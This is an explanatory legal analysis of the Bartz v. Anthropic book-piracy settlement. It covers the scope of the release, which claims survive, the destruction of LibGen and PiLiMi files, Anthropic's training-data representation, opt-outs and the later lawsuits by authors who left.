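The release stops at August 25, 2025, the day the two sides signed their term sheet. The agreement preserves claims over conduct after that date, but Alsup described the preserved claims as those arising "on or after" it, so it is unclear whether claims from that day are released.

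Within that period, owners give up claims over Anthropic's downloading, scanning, keeping and using the books, including to train models and develop products. The release also covers uploading. Anthropic got the files by torrenting, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file often send pieces of it to other users. Owners do not give up claims over what the models output.

The release is broader than the claim that was heading for trial, which concerned only the pirated copies. After a trial, the plaintiffs could have appealed Alsup's ruling that training was fair use. The Class has now given up that chance for Anthropic's past training on the listed books.

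The settlement releases only Anthropic, its subsidiaries, and their principals, employees and representatives. A Class member can no longer sue Ben Mann for downloading a listed book from LibGen, but can still sue another AI company that did the same.

The release also does not give Anthropic a license. A license would permit future use, and the agreement expressly gives no permission to torrent, scan or train on any book. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) stressed to authors that the settlement grants no license. This limit may also have helped the settlement win approval. In 2011 a New York court rejected a settlement over Google's book-scanning project because it would have released future claims. One objector complained that the *Bartz* release was too narrow, but Martínez-Olguín replied that a narrow release benefits the owners.

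The release binds owners who never filed a claim, unless they opted out. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed on September 2, gives the final number of claimed works as 449,731. That leaves 32,729 unclaimed, including about 1,800 whose owners opted out. The owners of nearly 31,000 works therefore gave up their legal claims without payment, apart from a few who have asked the court to accept late claim forms.

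The release took effect on the Effective Date, which *The Bartz settlement is in the books* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) calculates as August 20, 2026. Class Counsel told the court that both sides agreed the date had passed, because the only timely appeals concerned lawyers' fees. In October, the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website still described this as conditional on the court not allowing a late appeal to go forward.

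### Which claims survive

| Claim | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trained a model on a listed book in 2024 | No | This is past use of a listed book |
| Anthropic scanned a print copy of a listed book in 2024 | No | The release covers scanning as well as piracy |
| Anthropic trained a model on the same pirated copy in 2026 | Yes | The training came after the cut-off |
| Claude reproduced a listed book in 2024 | Yes | The release excludes outputs |
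| Claude reproduced a listed book in 2026 | Yes | The release excludes outputs and later conduct |
| Anthropic used an unlisted book in 2022 | Yes | The book is not on the Works List |
| Another company downloaded a listed book from LibGen | Yes | The release protects only Anthropic and its people |

Claims that the settlement doesn't release could still fail in court. If an owner sued over training done in 2026, Anthropic would cite Alsup's fair use ruling, but its defense would be weaker if it had used a pirated file that it had agreed to destroy.

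A claim over Claude's output requires an infringing output, and the *Bartz* plaintiffs alleged none. In the *Order on Fair Use*, Alsup assumed, as they contended, that the models had memorized books almost word for word. But he noted that Anthropic had added software to filter users' requests to Claude and its responses. A copyright owner would have to show that a substantial part of the book appeared in Claude's output despite the filtering.

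### Which files Anthropic must destroy

Anthropic agreed to destroy all files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them. It had 30 days from final judgment to destroy them and certify the destruction in writing to Class counsel. The court entered judgment on July 20, 2026, so the deadline was August 19, one day before the release took effect.

The release depends on a book's title, but the duty to destroy depends on where Anthropic got the file. The two often diverge:

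| Copy | Owner's past claims | What happens to the file |
|---|---|---|
| Listed book, from LibGen or PiLiMi | Given up | Anthropic must destroy it |
| Listed book, scanned from print | Given up | Anthropic may keep it |
| Unlisted book, from LibGen or PiLiMi | Kept | Anthropic must destroy it |
| Unlisted book, from Books3 | Kept | The agreement does not require destruction |

Suppose Anthropic had both a LibGen copy of *Low Tide*, the invented novel from 2015, and a scan of a print copy. The owners would give up their past claims over both, but Anthropic would have to destroy only the LibGen copy. It would also have to destroy its LibGen copy of *A Field Guide to Rust*, the invented book missing from the Works List.

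The agreement does not mention Books3. Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* was in all three pirated collections, but Anthropic must destroy only the LibGen and PiLiMi copies.

Destroying the files will make little practical difference to many authors, because Anthropic can keep using its scans of print books, which include every book at issue in the *Bartz* case.

The agreement does not require Anthropic to delete any model. A copyright owner might argue that it should, because the duty to destroy files extends to "any copies that originate from the torrented copies" and Alsup had assumed that a trained model contains "compressed" copies of its training books. But Martínez-Olguín treated deleting models as outside the settlement, and Anthropic has said it did not train its commercial models on these files.

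### Has Anthropic destroyed the files?

As of early December 2026, there was no public report that Anthropic had certified the destruction or postponed it. Class Counsel reported to the court two weeks after the deadline, but only about payments. The certificate goes to Class Counsel, not the court, so Anthropic could have delivered one without any public record.

Anthropic may also have had a good reason to wait to destroy the files. The agreement exempts anything the company has a legal duty to preserve, and companies generally have to keep evidence relevant to pending lawsuits. By August 2026, several groups of authors and publishers who had left the settlement were suing over the same downloads, so Anthropic probably had to keep at least some of the files, or a reliable record of them, until those cases ended.

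### Did Anthropic train Claude on these books?

In the settlement agreement, Anthropic represented that "neither the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets, nor any portions of those datasets" had been in the training corpus of any large language model it had released commercially.

News reports often suggest that the books were used to train Claude. The headline of ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes them as "used to train the Claude chatbot". The June 2025 fair use ruling seems to support this, since Alsup found that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of its pirated collections. He cited evidence that it had used at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi, and the plaintiffs' expert identified two more from PiLiMi.

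Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's statement covers only models it released commercially. It could have used the pirated files for research models and left them out of the commercial ones. Alsup noted that the company became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". He also wrote that Anthropic had used the authors' books to train Claude, but the company had scans of those books too and may have trained on the scans instead of the pirated copies.

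No court has tested the statement. During the lawsuit, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what data it had used to train various models, then demanded it back in April 2025. Alsup criticized the company for resisting disclosure and treated the gaps in the evidence as counting against it. Martínez-Olguín later quoted the statement in the District Court's *Order Granting Final Approval* without examining the evidence behind it.

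The statement also leaves out Books3. Alsup found that Anthropic had trained models on parts of that collection too, so Claude could have learned from pirated books even if the statement is entirely true. The ruling supports the claim that Anthropic trained some models on pirated books, but whether those included any version of Claude that the public has used remains unproven.

The release covers past training on listed books either way, so the answer does not change which claims survive. But if the statement proved false, Class members might ask the court to reopen the settlement, arguing that Anthropic had misled them.

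### Demands for more than money

One objector asked that the settlement require Anthropic to delete AI models, and another asked that it end training on scanned books. Others wanted it to include licensing schemes or require Claude to credit its sources.

Martínez-Olguín overruled all the objections because the requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. She pointed to three protections in the settlement: the destruction of the pirated files, Anthropic's statement about its training data, and the owners' right to sue over outputs and future conduct.

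Her answer is persuasive on deletion and scanned books. Given Alsup's fair use ruling, a trial over the pirated library was unlikely to produce an order on either unless the authors first overturned that ruling on appeal.

Licensing was a more realistic request, at least commercially. In spring 2024, Anthropic's Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, emailed major publishers about licensing books for training, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, as another large technology company soon did with one publisher. But a license requires terms for future use, and the settlement covers only past conduct. Owners can still negotiate with Anthropic, although the fair use ruling gives the company less reason to pay.

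### Leaving the settlement

Owners who wanted to keep all their claims could opt out until February 9, 2026. By then JND had received 350 valid requests covering 1,802 works, or about 0.4% of the list.

One owner's opt-out removed the book for all its owners. *Anthropic Suit Opt-Out Deadline Extended* (Hershberger, 2026) quotes the settlement website as saying that an opt-out excludes "every other legal and beneficial owner of your work". An author or publisher who opted out could therefore cost the other its half of the payment. JND had to tell anyone else who had claimed the book, but only the person who opted out could reverse the decision, and they had until March 9 to do so.

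Anthropic could have cancelled the settlement if owners withdrew too many works. The parties blacked out the threshold in the public copy of the agreement, a common precaution against opponents organizing just enough opt-outs to threaten a deal. Before cancelling, Anthropic would have had to negotiate with Class counsel and go to mediation. It never cancelled, so either the 1,802 works withdrawn fell below the threshold or the company chose to go ahead.

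Martínez-Olguín also accepted two late requests, from the novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells. Esquivel lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish. She learned of the settlement the day after the deadline, could not understand the notice, and then had a stroke that delayed her request until March 30. Castells, who said he never received a notice, was only a week late.

The judge refused the other late requests. One came from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer who had asked his publisher about the settlement in April but did not try to opt out until June 30. JND had mailed him three notices, and the judge thought that allowing a request so long after the deadline would undermine the settlement's finality.

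### The lawsuits by those who left

Writer Beware estimated in July 2026 that about a third of the writers who opted out had joined lawsuits against Anthropic.

Six authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou, filed the first of these lawsuits in December 2025. They accused Anthropic and several other AI companies of willful infringement and asked for up to $150,000 per work. They sued individually because they thought class settlements let companies dispose of valuable claims at "bargain-basement rates".

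The *Bartz* court faulted ClaimsHero, a law firm that had recruited clients for the case, for failing to tell authors clearly that signing up meant leaving the settlement. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*, all six plaintiffs attended a hearing in November 2025 to assure the court that nobody had duped them.

On June 8, 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts split up the case, reasoning that using the same pirate library did not justify suing all the companies together (Levy, 2026, *Anthropic, Nvidia Sway Judge to Split Authors' AI Copyright Suit*). The original case continues against Anthropic alone. Two publishers, Chicken Soup for the Soul and Cognella, have sued through the same lawyers.

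Anthropic wanted the *Bartz* court to hear the publishers' cases. In its *Motion to Relate Chicken Soup and Cognella to Bartz* (2026), it argues that they concern the same pirate libraries, models and fair use questions as those in *Bartz*. Martínez-Olguín (2026) had warned in April that she was unlikely to agree to an earlier version of this request. The choice of judge could matter because Alsup's ruling on training does not bind other judges.

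The largest suit is *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, named after plaintiff Thomas William Shakespeare. About 100 authors, estates and publishers, including Esquivel and Castells, filed it on June 17 against Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Ben Mann. They object to the uploading of their books as well as the downloading, and want the court to supervise the destruction of Anthropic's copies. They also seek damages under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows up to $25,000 for some violations.

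Each *Shakespeare* plaintiff wants a separate jury trial, and it was not clear in July whether the court would let so many people sue together. They have a better argument for suing together than the Carreyrou group had for suing several companies at once, because their claims all concern downloads by one company. But some joined the suit while still asking to opt out of the settlement late, and any whose request Martínez-Olguín refused remain in the Class and have released their claims.

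Daniel Benjamin Gilbert, who sued in May, is also trying to keep his publisher, Wiley, from sharing any award. His contract lets him sue at his own expense and keep everything he recovers if Wiley does not pursue an infringement after he asks it to. Gilbert gave Wiley 30 days to decide, and it did not answer in time. Wiley later said it had filed a claim in the settlement, but his opt-out had cancelled the claim. The court may have to decide whether filing that claim counted as pursuing the infringement.

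The *Shakespeare* case, which covers nearly 500 works according to EINPresswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026), shows the financial gamble. At about $3,127 a book, the settlement would have paid the owners of 500 works around $1.6 million. They would receive $375,000 at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work, or $75 million at the maximum of $150,000, before legal costs in either case.

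Alsup found that Mann knew the LibGen books were pirated, which would help the plaintiffs prove willfulness. A $75 million award is also far less likely to raise the constitutional objections that made a multibillion-dollar class verdict risky. But the plaintiffs have to prove their case from the beginning, because Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing and the agreement bars using the settlement as evidence of liability. No public report of a trial or damages award in any of these suits had appeared by early December 2026.
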